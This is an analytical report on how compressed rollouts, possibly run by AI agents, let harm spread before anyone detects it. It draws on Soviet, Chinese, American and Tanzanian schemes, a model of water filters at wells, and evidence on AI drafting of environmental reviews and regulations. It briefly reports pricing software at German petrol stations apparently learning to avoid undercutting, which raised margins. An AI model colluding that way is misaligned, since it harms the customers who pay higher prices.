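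The change of operation did not end the damage either, because the dam's outlets were too small to flush out the silt. Wu and colleagues found that the level at Tongguan fell during 1962 but then rose again, and in 1969 it was almost a metre and a half higher than in March 1962. By the autumn of 1964, about 3.7 billion cubic metres of silt lay between Tongguan and the dam, equal to about 38% of the reservoir's capacity of about 9.75 billion at its flood-control level. *One dam mistake after another leaves $4.4bn bill* (McDonald, 2004) gives a similar figure, reporting that the reservoir lost 40% of its storage within four years. An early halt had been possible, but repair took over a decade. Engineers rebuilt the outlets between 1965 and 1973, and from 1974 the silt leaving the reservoir roughly balanced the silt coming in.

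One part of the plan, the flooding of land, stopped well short of its full extent. The approved design would have flooded the homes of 900,000 people. Shaanxi province, which stood to lose much of the land, objected for years, and in 1958 the leadership agreed to store water at a lower level. About 319,000 people lost their homes to the reservoir, and a landslide displaced another 85,000. Some of the families had moved unnecessarily, since the water never reached their land. The government could save the other homes because it could fill the reservoir in stages, though it could not build the dam wall that way. Political resistance prompted the decision to store less water, which came two years before any silt had settled and so was not a response to the damage.

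### The other dams on the river

Sanmenxia was one of 46 dams that the 1955 plan proposed for the Yellow River. Building slowly ought to help most with a plan like this, because a failure at one dam can change the design of the next.

Accounts of how far the series had progressed seem to conflict. McDonald calls Sanmenxia the first dam on the Yellow River. If that is right, only one of the 46 dams (about 2%) was standing when the reservoir began to fill in 1960. Watkins, in *The San-men (Three Gate) Gorge Dam on the Yellow River*, writes that construction had begun at all the sites by 1958. Both could be true, because starting a dam is much easier than finishing one. The number of dams complete in March 1962 is uncertain, but it was probably a small part of the 46.

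It is also unclear how much the silting changed the remaining dams. In 1960 the Soviet Union withdrew its experts from China over an ideological quarrel, and they took plans and equipment with them. In Watkins's account, nothing more was heard about the projects for fifteen years, until the government announced in 1974 and 1975 that they were complete. Builders at the other sites would have had time to learn from Sanmenxia, though much of that time came from the diplomatic break. The case supports the idea that building separate dams in sequence leaves room for learning, but it doesn't establish that China's planners used the opportunity.

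### The American plains

Unlike the Soviet campaign, the settlement of the Great Plains had no single principal directing it. Farmers began ploughing the grassland in large numbers after the Homestead Act of 1862 offered settlers free land, and they continued for about two generations. If slowness alone reliably protected against harm, it should have done so here.

Dust storms alarmed new arrivals in Kansas as early as 1874, and families left in dry periods in the 1870s and 1890s. Settlers came back when the rain returned. The ploughed area grew between dry spells, so the earlier ones did milder damage that was easier to dismiss as bad luck. Historians disagree about how many of the families who left did so because of damaged soil rather than drought or low prices.

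The drought of the 1930s was long enough to reveal the damage. Rainfall at Dodge City, in Kansas, averaged 400 millimetres a year in that decade, compared with about 610 in the 1940s, and some 40,000 families left the plains. By then farmers had already ploughed most of the land they would ever plough, so there was little left to save. The expansion had taken decades, but soil damage of this kind shows only in a drought, and the wait for a bad enough run of dry years was even longer.

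Farmers on the southern plains repeated the mistake soon after the Dust Bowl ended in 1939, even though its causes were common knowledge and the federal government had set up a soil conservation service in 1935. In the wetter years from 1942 to 1952, they ploughed about 1.6 million hectares of the remaining grassland, most of it too dry or too sandy for permanent crops. Drought came back in the early 1950s, and in 1956 a larger area was open to severe wind erosion than ever before. The farmers had seen some good harvests since the Dust Bowl, which apparently influenced them more than the disaster had.

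### Villages by deadline

Tanzania's villagization campaign began with several years of trying to persuade farmers to move from scattered homesteads into planned villages. In late 1973 President Julius Nyerere made the move compulsory, with a deadline of the end of 1976. Officials moved at least five million people in those three years, often by force.

Farmers can judge unfamiliar land only by farming it, usually for several seasons, including at least one dry one. In three years, the first villages had time for two or three harvests and the last villages had time for hardly any. Scott argues that the move cut people off from fields whose soil and rainfall they understood, and inspecting the finished houses would not reveal that loss.

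Food production fell during the campaign, and Tanzania had to import large amounts of grain. But there was also a drought, so it is hard to say how much of the shortage came from the moves, or how many people officials had moved by the time the harm was clear. It is safer to conclude that the schedule left little time to change course. Anyone who correctly blamed the villages after the first poor harvest would have had at most two years before the campaign ended, and a government using soldiers and militia to meet a deadline was unlikely to stop and investigate.

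### Damage that people had foretold

Late evidence was only part of the problem. In two of these cases, someone had described the damage before the work began or while the work could still be changed cheaply.

Rowe writes that opponents of the Virgin Lands Campaign pointed to the region's strong winds and low rainfall, commonly near 250 millimetres a year, and feared that a long drought would bring a second Dust Bowl. Baraev later said that methods borrowed from the European part of the Soviet Union had been plainly unsuitable for the dry steppe from the first days. Canadian scientists had begun to control the same kind of erosion in the 1930s.

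Malenkov's alternative, usually remembered as the cautious one, was to plough only 20 million hectares. At the pace the crews were working, they would have reached that figure during 1955. His smaller plan would have limited the damage, but it would have given no more time to notice it than Khrushchev's did. A limit on size limits harm even when everyone is wrong about how long the harm takes to appear, whereas a slower pace helps only if somebody is watching and the evidence comes in time.

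Huang Wanli, a hydrologist who had studied in the United States, warned about the Sanmenxia dam in 1957 and also proposed a remedy. He argued that a river must be able to carry its silt onwards and that the planned soil conservation would not stop the silt from building up. He opposed all large dams on main rivers, but asked that any that were built at least have large openings at the base to flush the silt through. American engineers had recommended the same thing in the 1940s. A younger colleague, Wen Shanzhang, proposed a lower dam that would let silt pass and displace fewer than 150,000 people.

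Most of the experts at a symposium that June agreed with Huang about the openings, and the approved design included twelve. The builders then filled them with concrete on the advice of Soviet experts and a senior Chinese engineer. Shang reports that workers had reopened all twelve by 1967, at a cost of ten million yuan each. The authorities denounced Huang as a "rightist" and sent him to hard labour.

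The openings would have made the mistake cheaper to correct without delaying the dam by much, and the planners only had to admit that they might be wrong about the silt. Malenkov's critics and Huang's critics could both answer that the predicted harm had not happened yet. A faster rollout leaves less time for the harm to appear before the work is done, so avoiding it depends almost entirely on whether the principal takes predictions seriously.

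### When slowness did protect

Long before AI, human organisations often carried out plans faster than the harm appeared, though for different reasons. The Virgin Lands consisted of thousands of separate fields, so planners could in principle have learned from the first ones before ploughing the rest, but crews ploughed most of them in two seasons. The dam wall at Sanmenxia was a single structure, so there were no separate parts to learn from. On the Great Plains the work was slow and could be done in stages, but the decisive drought came even later.

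Slowness helps most when a plan has many separate parts, people build them one after another, and the early parts show their damage while many others are still unbuilt. The Virgin Lands could have met these conditions. If the crews had spread the 43 million hectares evenly over ten years, they would have ploughed about 17 million by the February 1958 conference on erosion, instead of 39 million. A halt then would have spared more than half of the land, though waiting until the storms of 1962 would have reduced that to about a fifth. The actual conference did not produce a halt, so Khrushchev might well have wasted the opportunity that a slower pace created.

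These cases probably understate how well slow execution limits harm, because people rarely write books about schemes that were cancelled after their third site failed.

The cases also suggest that AI agents would make the most difference in plans that people now carry out slowly, site by site, and sometimes stop in time. Faster execution would have added little harm at Sanmenxia, where the silt problem could not have shown before the dam was complete, and not very much in the Virgin Lands, where tractors already ploughed the land faster than the damage appeared.

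| Scheme | Main rollout | First clear damage | Share done by then | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virgin Lands, light soils | 1954–57 | 1954–55 | 26–70% | Local damage continued; national conference in 1958 |
| Virgin Lands, heavier soils | 1954–57 | 1960–63 | About 90% or more | More fallow and soil protection after 1964 |
| Sanmenxia Dam | 1957–60 | 1960–62 | 100% | New operating rules in 1962; outlets rebuilt 1965–73 |
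| The 46 Yellow River dams | From the late 1950s | 1960–62, at Sanmenxia | Uncertain, probably small | Soviet withdrawal disrupted the work; effect of the silting unclear |
| US Great Plains | 1860s–1920s | 1930s | Most | Conservation measures, then new ploughing in 1942–52 |
| Tanzanian villages | 1973–76 | Mid-1970s, mixed with drought | Uncertain | Officials had moved at least five million people by 1976 |

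## How much more is committed when a rollout is compressed?

Past schemes suggest that faster execution adds the most harm to plans that people now carry out slowly. A small model, made for this report, illustrates how much it adds, using numbers that don't describe any real plan.

Suppose a health ministry wants to fit a new kind of water filter at 10,000 village wells. After four years of use (M), the filter starts to release a toxic metal into the water. It takes another year for someone to notice the resulting illness and trace it to the filter (D), and a further year for the ministry to stop the work (R). The stopping lag S is therefore six years. If crews fit filters at a steady pace and the first filter is enough to reveal the fault, the share of the plan they carry out before the halt is

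share = min(1, S/T).

The "min" caps the share at 100%, because crews can't do more than the whole plan. The share is 6/50, or 12%, for a rollout time T of 50 years, 60% for ten years, and 100% for one year. In the one-year case, the crews finish three years before anyone could detect the fault.

Only the ratio of S to T matters, so a ten-week plan with a six-week stopping lag also reaches 60%. If AI agents carry out a plan faster, exposure grows by the same factor until it covers the whole plan, so it can grow by at most a factor of T/S. That is about 8.3 for the 50-year plan and 1.7 for the ten-year plan. A plan that already takes less than six years gains no exposure.

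### When only some sites reveal the damage

The fault will not always show at the first site. Suppose crews fit r filters a year, and each has a probability p of leading to a recognisable illness. Let p be only one in a hundred, either because the other filters are sound or because the harm around them is too slight to see.

On average, the hundredth filter (1/p) is the first to cause a recognisable illness. Six years pass between fitting that filter and the halt, and in that time the crews fit another r × S filters. The expected number of wells with the new filter when work stops is therefore

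exposure = 1/p + r × S, up to the size of the whole plan.

| Wells a year (r) | Rollout time (T) | Wells up to the first that shows damage (1/p) | Wells added in the next six years (r × S) | Total at the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 years | 100 | 1,200 | 1,300 |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 100 | 6,000 | 6,100 |
| 10,000 | 1 year | 100 | All the rest | 10,000 |

Fitting filters faster leaves 1/p unchanged, because the ministry still needs about a hundred filters to find the fault, but it increases r × S in proportion. At 1,000 wells a year instead of 200, crews reach the hundredth well after about five weeks instead of six months. The halt then comes slightly sooner, after 6.1 years instead of 6.5, but by that time 4,800 more wells have the filter.

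Luck changes these totals only a little. There is about a one-in-twenty chance that more than 300 filters are installed before the first one that shows damage, which would put the total about 200 wells above the average.

### Patients already enrolled

Medical statisticians have done the same arithmetic for drug trials. In a group-sequential trial, researchers check the results partway through and stop early if the drug clearly works or clearly doesn't, which spares later patients. *Evaluating the impact of outcome delay...* (Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason, 2023) examines what happens when each patient's result takes a long time to arrive.

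In one of their examples, a trial enrols eight patients a month, up to 200, and each result takes a year. The first check needs results from 66 patients. By the time those results are in, the trial has enrolled another 96 patients (8 × 12), and if it then stops, it will have treated them needlessly. The 66 patients correspond to 1/p and the 96 to r × S.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the loss depends on the ratio of the delay to the recruitment period, just as exposure depends on S/T. Once the delay exceeds a quarter of the recruitment period, the trial typically loses at least half of the expected saving in patients. They applied their formulas to a schizophrenia trial that planned to recruit 220 people in seven months and measure the outcome after about six. The public registry didn't describe the trial's stopping rules, so they assumed several plausible ones. Under the rules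 that best fitted the planned size, all 220 patients would have joined before the first check, whereas a trial with no early check would have needed only 214.

A theoretical result in machine learning has a similar form. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) studies programs that make repeated choices, such as which advert to show, and learn the outcome of each one later. A program's regret is how much worse it does than if it had made the best single choice throughout. When outcomes follow stable probabilities, delay adds a term to the upper limit on regret. This term grows with the largest number of choices awaiting results at any one time, which in the wells example is roughly r × S.

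When outcomes aren't guaranteed to follow a stable pattern, delay multiplies the limit instead. For a typical method, whose regret grows with the square root of the number of choices, a constant delay of 99 choices makes the limit ten times as large. The model of the wells assumes a stable pattern, because it treats them as alike and unchanging. If conditions keep shifting, what the ministry learns from old wells may not apply to new ones, and delay could increase regret by much more than the formula suggests.

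### Plans that finish before the stopping lag

Once T is below S, making the plan even faster adds no exposure. All 10,000 wells have the filter by the time of the halt, whether the work took five years, one year or one month. In the Virgin Lands campaign, T was already below S.

Damage often builds up for as long as a site is in use, so the number of sites isn't a complete measure of harm. If the first filter reveals the fault and the rollout halts in year six, use by then totals 3,600 well-years in the 50-year rollout, 18,000 in the ten-year rollout and 55,000 in the one-year rollout. An instant rollout would reach 60,000, so compressing the schedule below one year adds little by this measure too. If the filter is good, a faster rollout is better, because more villages get clean water sooner.

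### More plans before the first result

Speed matters again if the ministry starts a new plan as soon as it finishes the last one. If S is six years, the ministry can start S/T plans before it can judge the first by its damage. That is six plans if each takes a year, and 72 if each takes a month. If one plan in ten is seriously harmful, the ministry will on average have started 0.6 harmful plans in the first case and about seven in the second.

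These numbers are upper limits for a principal who carries out one plan at a time. Money, political attention and the supply of ideas limit how many plans a government can start, and AI agents may relieve those shortages less than they speed up the work. But even a smaller number of plans could be a serious problem, because later plans often depend on earlier ones. If the ministry's second plan closes the old treatment works because the wells now have filters, removing the filters becomes much harder. Collingridge described this problem of other systems growing up around a technology, but here the dependence forms before there is any evidence about the first plan.

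### Which plan did the damage?

Overlapping plans also make it harder to find the cause of damage. Suppose the ministry fits the filters in year one, replaces the pumps in year two and subsidises a new pesticide in year three. If villagers fall ill in year five, any of the three plans, or a combination of them, could be responsible.

Researchers who study social policy already have this problem. They usually estimate a policy's effect by comparing places that adopted it at different times. But governments often change several related policies at once, and other governments then adopt the same set. Matthay, Hagan and colleagues (2021), in *The Revolution Will Be Hard to Evaluate*, measured this overlap in 13 databases of policies on subjects such as poverty, tobacco and firearms. For 65% of the policies, other policies in the same database accounted for more than 90% of the variation in where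 and when governments adopted them. This leaves very little independent variation for estimating each policy's own effect.

They then ran simulations to compare the real pattern of adoption with one in which each policy was adopted independently. The real pattern raised the variance of the estimated effects by a median factor of 57. Margins of error would then be about seven and a half times as wide, and researchers would need very roughly 57 times as much data for the same precision. The exact multiple depends on the databases and on the choice to control for every other policy in each one. But if researchers leave the other policies out, a useless policy that governments usually adopt together with an effective one will look effective too.

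The restrictions introduced in the first months of COVID-19 are a good example of a compressed rollout. *Preparing for a future COVID-19 wave*, an analysis of restrictions in Germany, cites a finding that almost 80% of OECD countries adopted the same measures within two weeks. The German states could have introduced the seven measures it covers in 13,700 sequences, including those that use only some of the measures. But no state started with limits on personal contact, for instance, so the data can't fully separate the effect of those limits from that of earlier measures.

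But overlap doesn't have to cause confusion. In Microsoft's *A/B Interactions*, Monwhea Jeng describes products on which the company runs hundreds of tests a day, with many users in several tests at once. For each test, users are assigned at random to the old or the new version, independently of every other test, so the effects of the other tests average out. Jeng checked every pair of tests running on a single day in each of four products to see whether one test changed the measured effect of another. Three products showed no sign of this, and in the fourth it happened in about one in 50,000 comparisons.

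Attributing harm to a particular plan fails mainly when plans reach the same places in the same order. A ministry could avoid this by randomizing which wells get which plan and when, and AI agents could easily manage such a schedule. But if every plan reaches every well within a month, the wells' start dates for any plan differ by at most a month, which is too little to help investigators trace damage that takes four years to appear.

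Confusion about causes lengthens D, which increases exposure. If D rises from one year to three, S rises from six years to eight. The two extra years add 400 wells at a pace of 200 a year, or 2,000 at 1,000 a year. If each plan takes one year, eight plans can start before the first result instead of six. Each additional plan is another possible cause to rule out, so a longer delay may cause further delay.

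### How other assumptions change the result

Several of the model's assumptions will not hold for real plans. This table shows the expected number of wells with the new filter when the rollout is halted, under different assumptions. Unless stated otherwise, M is four years, and D and R are one year each.

| Assumption | 200 wells a year | 1,000 wells a year | 10,000 wells a year |
|---|---|---|---|
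| One filter in 100 shows damage | 1,300 | 6,100 | 10,000 |
| One filter in 5,000 shows damage | 5,300 | 8,800 | 10,000 |
| Damage shows only in a drought, which comes one year in ten | 2,400 | 7,700 | 10,000 |
| Harm begins only once 4,000 wells have the filter | 5,200 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Theory gives a warning after two years, and the ministry stops a year later | 600 | 3,000 | 10,000 |

When visible damage is very rare, a slow rollout protects less. At any speed, the ministry needs thousands of filters in use to find the fault, so speed doesn't affect most of the exposure. If the fault shows only in a drought, the wait depends on the weather, not on how many filters are in use, so all of the exposure grows with speed until the plan is complete.

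Some harm appears only above a certain scale. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no record of which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden shifts in how often and how quickly each station changed its prices. In areas with two stations, profit margins rose by about 38% when both had adopted the software, but did not change when only one had. The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted it, possibly because the programs needed that long to learn that undercutting each other was unprofitable.

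A trial at isolated stations would have shown no harm, no matter how long it ran. For harm of this kind, M starts only when use passes the threshold, so a slow rollout gives no warning before that point, but it still limits how far the plan goes beyond the threshold. If the ministry's total need were below 4,000 wells, the harm would never begin.

The pace of work can also vary. Suppose a ten-year rollout starts slowly and speeds up at a constant rate. If the hundredth filter reveals the fault, crews will have fitted about 4,900 filters by the halt, compared with 6,100 in a steady rollout, because they did little in the early years. But if it takes 1,000 filters to reveal the fault, the total is about 8,400 instead of 7,000, because the crews are working fast by the time evidence starts to appear. Mukherjee and colleagues found that accelerating recruitment increased the loss in trials. With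 a two-month delay in a two-stage trial, the loss rose from 21% of the expected saving to 31%. This fits the pattern, since their first check needed a large part of the sample. Fast work at the start is worse in either case, because more sites are already in use when the first evidence appears.

Damage can also appear sooner in some places than in others. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) describes how software companies try out a new version on some devices before releasing it to all. If the new version has a memory leak (it fails to free memory it no longer needs), some devices crash within minutes and others after hours, so the first warning comes from the devices that fail soonest. If a few of the ministry's filters failed after two years instead of four and officials acted on them, S would fall to four years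 and the ten-year rollout would stop at about 40%. The one-year rollout would already be complete. Officials might, however, dismiss the early failures as a local problem.

A warning from theory reduces exposure only if it arrives before the rollout is finished. A one-year rollout is complete by year two, so a warning then is too late to prevent exposure, although it could still prompt the ministry to remove the filters before they turn toxic. To prevent the exposure, the warning would have to come before the rollout starts or in its first few months.

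### When does the gap widen?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar comparison for AI itself, between the interval at which important AI changes reach deployment and the time people need to assess those changes and respond adequately. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. Rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing may become less effective while governments are still working on them, because developers can now also improve results by using more computing when a model answers.

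Sienicki and Sienicki warn that this mismatch alone does not imply a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can control. The gap also depends on the size of each change, existing safety margins and improvements in control. Existing restrictions may cover a new behaviour, or developers may delay deployment until better safeguards are ready.

The well model supports their caution. If the ministry starts a plan every month and needs six years to judge each one, it always has 72 plans without a result after the first six years. This backlog is large, but it grows only if plans get faster, the stopping lag gets longer, or investigators can't keep up. For example, if 12 plans start each year and investigators can judge only four, the backlog grows by eight plans a year. Even a growing backlog may do little damage if the plans are small or easy to reverse.

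Unlike Sienicki and Sienicki's response time, the stopping lag separates the wait for damage from the work of assessing it. This matters because even if D and R both fell to zero, the ministry could still start 48 monthly plans before the first filter began to release metal.

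## Which parts of a rollout does AI speed up?

In the model of the wells, every part of the rollout sped up by the same factor. Real plans go through design, legal drafting, approval, procurement (finding and paying suppliers), physical work and daily administration, and AI agents can do much more in some of these stages than in others. The evidence includes many government targets but few measured results.

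### Why the slowest stage governs

Suppose a construction project takes ten years, three of them for paperwork and seven for building. If AI agents cut the paperwork by 90%, it takes 0.3 years and the project takes 7.3. Even instant paperwork would leave seven years. In general, if office work takes up a share f of the time and becomes k times faster, then

new time = old time × (1 − f + f/k).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it for programs in which only some steps can run faster. The table applies it to three invented plans, with k = 10.

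| Plan | Office work | Everything else | Total now | Total with faster office work | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large construction project | 36 months | 84 months | 120 months | 88 months | 1.4 times |
| Regulation with public consultation | 12 months | 6 months | 18 months | 7 months | 2.5 times |
| New benefit rule, applied case by case | 11.5 months | Two weeks' notice | 12 months | 7 weeks | 7.3 times |

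Shortening a rollout doesn't always increase exposure. If all three years of paperwork come before work on the first site, cutting them only makes building start earlier. Building still takes seven years, so with a stopping lag of six years it would halt at about 86% of its full extent either way. But the principal gains time to start another plan, which adds to the number of plans running without a result.

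Speeding up paperwork that recurs at every site is more dangerous. Suppose each well needs its own permit, the permit office handles 200 a year, and the crews could fit 1,000 filters a year. The permits limit the plan to 200 wells a year. If agents make the office ten times faster, it can issue 2,000 permits a year, but the crews can still fit only 1,000 filters. If one filter in 100 shows damage, the expected number of wells fitted by the time of the halt rises from 1,300 to 6,100. Making the permit office even faster would not speed up the plan until the ministry hired more crews.

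The effect of using AI in a stage depends on how much faster the stage becomes and whether that stage was delaying the others.

### Drafting environmental reviews

The most careful measurements concern environmental impact statements. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), federal agencies often have to write one before they approve a large project such as a power line or a mine. The Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) builds AI tools for this work through a programme called PermitAI. Its researchers worked with OpenAI to test how well AI agents can draft parts of a statement.

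*DraftNEPABench*, by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, based its test on 102 sections, averaging about 1,270 words, from 22 published statements. Nineteen experts with experience of such drafting wrote instructions and a marking scheme for each section and listed the source documents. Three coding agents (AI agents built mainly for writing software) then planned each section, read the sources, wrote a draft and checked it without human help. Each agent did every task five times. A draft took 8 to 14 minutes on average, depending on the agent.

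For 25 of the tasks, AI judges picked the best of each agent's five drafts, and the expert who had set the task marked it from 1 to 5, where 4 means mostly correct. Anthropic's Claude Code averaged 4.1, Google's Gemini CLI 3.4 and OpenAI's Codex CLI 3.2. An agency that ran an agent only once per section should expect somewhat worse drafts.

The agents wrote clearly but made mistakes with facts, data and citations. Some drafts from Codex CLI took more work to fix than writing the section without AI would have. Simple descriptions, such as those of local air quality, were usable more often than sections that required combining several kinds of data.

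In its announcement of the results, OpenAI (2026) put the potential saving from agents at 1 to 5 hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of drafting time. This is an estimate by the 19 experts and isn't based on timing staff with and without agents. If the five hours and the 15% describe the same subsections, a person needs about 33 hours to draft one. Even if an agent wrote it in ten minutes, about 28 hours of work would remain, presumably for reading, checking and correcting.

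The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that the median impact statement took 2.2 years in 2024. If staff spent all that time drafting, a 15% saving would be about four months. The real saving would be smaller, because field surveys, meetings with other agencies and public comment take up part of the 2.2 years.

The 15% saving is probably too low for current systems. The test used models from 2025, and Acharya and colleagues note that all three companies have released better ones since. A model that makes fewer mistakes leaves less to correct, so the saving could grow quickly. But in PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (June 2026), Acharya still says the systems need human oversight. The benchmark also supplied the right documents for every task, which doesn't happen in a real project.

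OpenAI expects the average approval time for federally reviewed infrastructure to fall from months to weeks. Faster drafting alone could not achieve this for projects that need a full environmental impact statement. According to Resources' *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects*, about 60% of the projects in its sample completed the statement within two years, but developers also faced other long delays before their plants began operating.

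Changing the review procedure might save more time than writing reviews faster. An agency can review a whole programme once and then write shorter reviews for each site, which is called tiering. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA insights* (2026) reports that tiered impact statements are faster than standard ones, though the comparison leaves out the time spent on the first, broader review. Only 161 of 1,326 reviews for low-carbon projects were programme-wide or tiered. AI could make tiering easier and so remove paperwork that recurs at every site. PermitAI, for example, already has a tool for searching more than 140,000 past NEPA documents.

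### Thirty days to a draft regulation

Gregory Zerzan, general counsel of the US Department of Transportation, wants a regulation to go from idea to complete draft, ready for the White House's regulatory office to review, in 30 days. He said Google's Gemini model should need no more than 20 minutes for the draft itself. In December 2025, more than 100 of the department's staff watched a demonstration of Gemini writing a proposed regulation. ProPublica reports that the presenter expected the model to do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations.

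One employee recalled that the document Gemini produced in the demonstration seemed to lack the legal text that would go into the federal code. Some staff thought the plan was irresponsible because the department's rules cover things like gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. According to meeting notes, Zerzan told colleagues that the department didn't need a perfect rule, or even a very good one, saying, "We want good enough." A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

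The 30 days end where approval begins. One of the department's own recent rules, on how it makes and enforces rules, gives an idea of what follows. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) proposed it on 16 May 2025 and published the final version on 27 April 2026, which is 346 days later. If drafting such a rule used to take six months and now took 30 days, the total would fall from about 529 days to 376, or by 29%. (This leaves out the White House review before publication, and one rule may not be typical.)

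An agency can shorten approval by skipping public comment, but that is a legal and political decision that doesn't depend on how fast the agency drafts the rule. Just Security's *Trump Administration's Deregulatory Playbook* finds that, a year into the administration, agencies had sometimes resisted White House pressure to skip comment broadly when repealing rules. Hasty drafting can also cause delay later, because the agency may have to start again if a court strikes the rule down. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports mounting concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

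Federal agencies are also using AI on parts of the approval stage. According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), they are developing tools that sort public comments, and the Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts regulatory documents. Sorting comments faster could shorten the months of work after the comment period closes, but it doesn't shorten the comment period itself.

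Regulation has so far changed far less than announced. A leaked presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting group, proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. In *Can Trump's Regulatory Reforms Be Measured?*, McLaughlin (2026) found that the federal code had lost 0.57% of its words and 0.87% of its restrictions, which he counts by words such as "shall" and "must". Agencies issued 126 significant rules in the administration's first year, compared with 77 in the first year of Trump's first term and 164 in Joe Biden's first year. McLaughlin did not study AI, and the year he examined ended only weeks after the demonstration at the Transportation Department, so his figures can't be used to test the department's plan.

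Virginia has gone further. Bull, who directed the office responsible, writes in *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform* that state agencies had cut a quarter of their regulatory requirements before an AI pilot began in 2025, and that the total has since passed 35%. He doesn't separate what AI added from what agencies would have cut anyway. He says the AI takes about 20 seconds to produce a rough cost–benefit analysis of a regulation, and 15 to 20 minutes for a fuller one that searches for studies. If the tool finds no source, it makes a guess and marks it as one. Officials still review the output, but Bull says reviewing it is far quicker than producing it themselves.

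A regulation often takes effect everywhere on one day, so its T may already be close to zero, and faster drafting can hardly shorten it. Faster drafting does bring that day forward, and it lets an agency make or repeal more rules before learning what the earlier ones did. In the well model, this mostly increases the number of plans awaiting judgement, not the speed at which each one spreads.

### Design, buying and building

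Agents have become good at some kinds of design. *DRAFT-Bench* (November 2026) tests them on commercial design work in which the client's requirements change partway through and the agent must leave protected parts of the design alone. The agent Astra completed the work in all 43 test conditions, and Claude in 35. The benchmark also covers requests for quotation, the documents a buyer uses to ask suppliers for prices. Of the 39 cases that both attempted, Astra succeeded in 36 and Claude in 34.

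These results suggest that agents can take over much of the routine work of designing and ordering a product. They don't show that an expert would accept the designs or that a factory could make them, and some files had the right structure but doubtful content. Designing a dam also requires fieldwork. An agent can compare a hundred versions of the dam in a day, but engineers still need to drill into the rock and measure the river's flow over several seasons.

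Procurement has fixed waits as well. The European Union's 2014 procurement directive, for example, normally gives suppliers at least 30 days to answer an open tender. Bidders with their own AI agents might need less time, and governments could then shorten the period, but only if the rule were changed.

AI agents speed up physical work least. They can schedule crews better and order parts before the crews run out, which may remove much of the waiting. But concrete still takes time to harden, and a government that wants five times as many wells fitted in a year needs roughly five times as many fitters, vans and filters. If paperwork was the bottleneck, the government may already have the money for these, as often happens when slow permits cause a programme to underspend its budget.

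The opposite happened in the Virgin Lands, where physical work was the fastest stage and the surveys fell behind. AI agents might have helped by producing soil maps sooner, but only if the crews had waited for them.

### Half a government in two years

The largest announced programme for daily administration is in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes systems that carry out a series of actions and make decisions without human intervention. The government will assess ministers and directors general partly on "their speed in implementing the new standards".

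This adds to an earlier project, an office the country's Cabinet approved in 2025 to use AI to help write laws and monitor their effects. Officials forecast that it would make drafting up to 70% faster.

The published record since April 2026 is mostly about preparation:

- In May, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026), the team was identifying the requirements and mechanisms it would need.
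- In August, more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop that launched the part of the project concerned with strategy and policy, as *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports.
- In late November, the Cabinet approved a strategy and a shared platform called FedAI, and the government named the platform's first 17 partners.

In *UAE's next AI leap*, Gokulan lists the strategy's targets, which include training 80,000 federal employees and cutting the time government operations take by at least half. Seven of the 24 months had passed by then. A government can prepare for seven months and then move very fast, so the slow start is weak evidence about whether it will meet the deadline. It's also hard to tell what would count as success, because "half of sectors, services and operations" could mean half of all decisions or an AI tool somewhere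 in half of all departments.

Even meeting the stated target would increase exposure. If a permit office became twice as fast and the crews could keep up, the ministry would fit 400 filters a year instead of 200, and the expected number of wells at the halt would rise from 1,300 to 2,500, nearly doubling the damage. A tenfold speed-up would add much more.

How the government judges its officials may matter as much as the technology. A director whose assessment depends on fast adoption has a reason to play down early problems, which would lengthen D and R. The April announcement promises a phased rollout with continuous assessment of performance and impact, which could counter that incentive if the assessors are independent of the people they assess.

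### Speed limits and the case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform consequential areas of life over decades, not years. They distinguish four stages: the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, adoption by a person or firm, and diffusion, the wider spread of their use through society. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in AI models doesn't bring an equally sudden change in how hospitals or ministries work.

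Product development is slow because many failures appear only in real use, and developers of products such as self-driving cars have to look for them cautiously. The essay gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in its developer's own tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

Diffusion is slow because organisations have to change. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish using a technology from relying on it. They cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

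If they are right, fast execution is a less urgent worry, at least for public services and infrastructure, because the organisational slowness that saved 30 of the landlord's flats would keep protecting people for a long time.

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that many professionals in consequential fields took up chatbots quickly, often without waiting for their institutions to approve. Use has kept growing since. The leading systems now have at least 700 million weekly users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the US government's inventory of 3,611 AI uses suggests that institutions are now adopting AI too.

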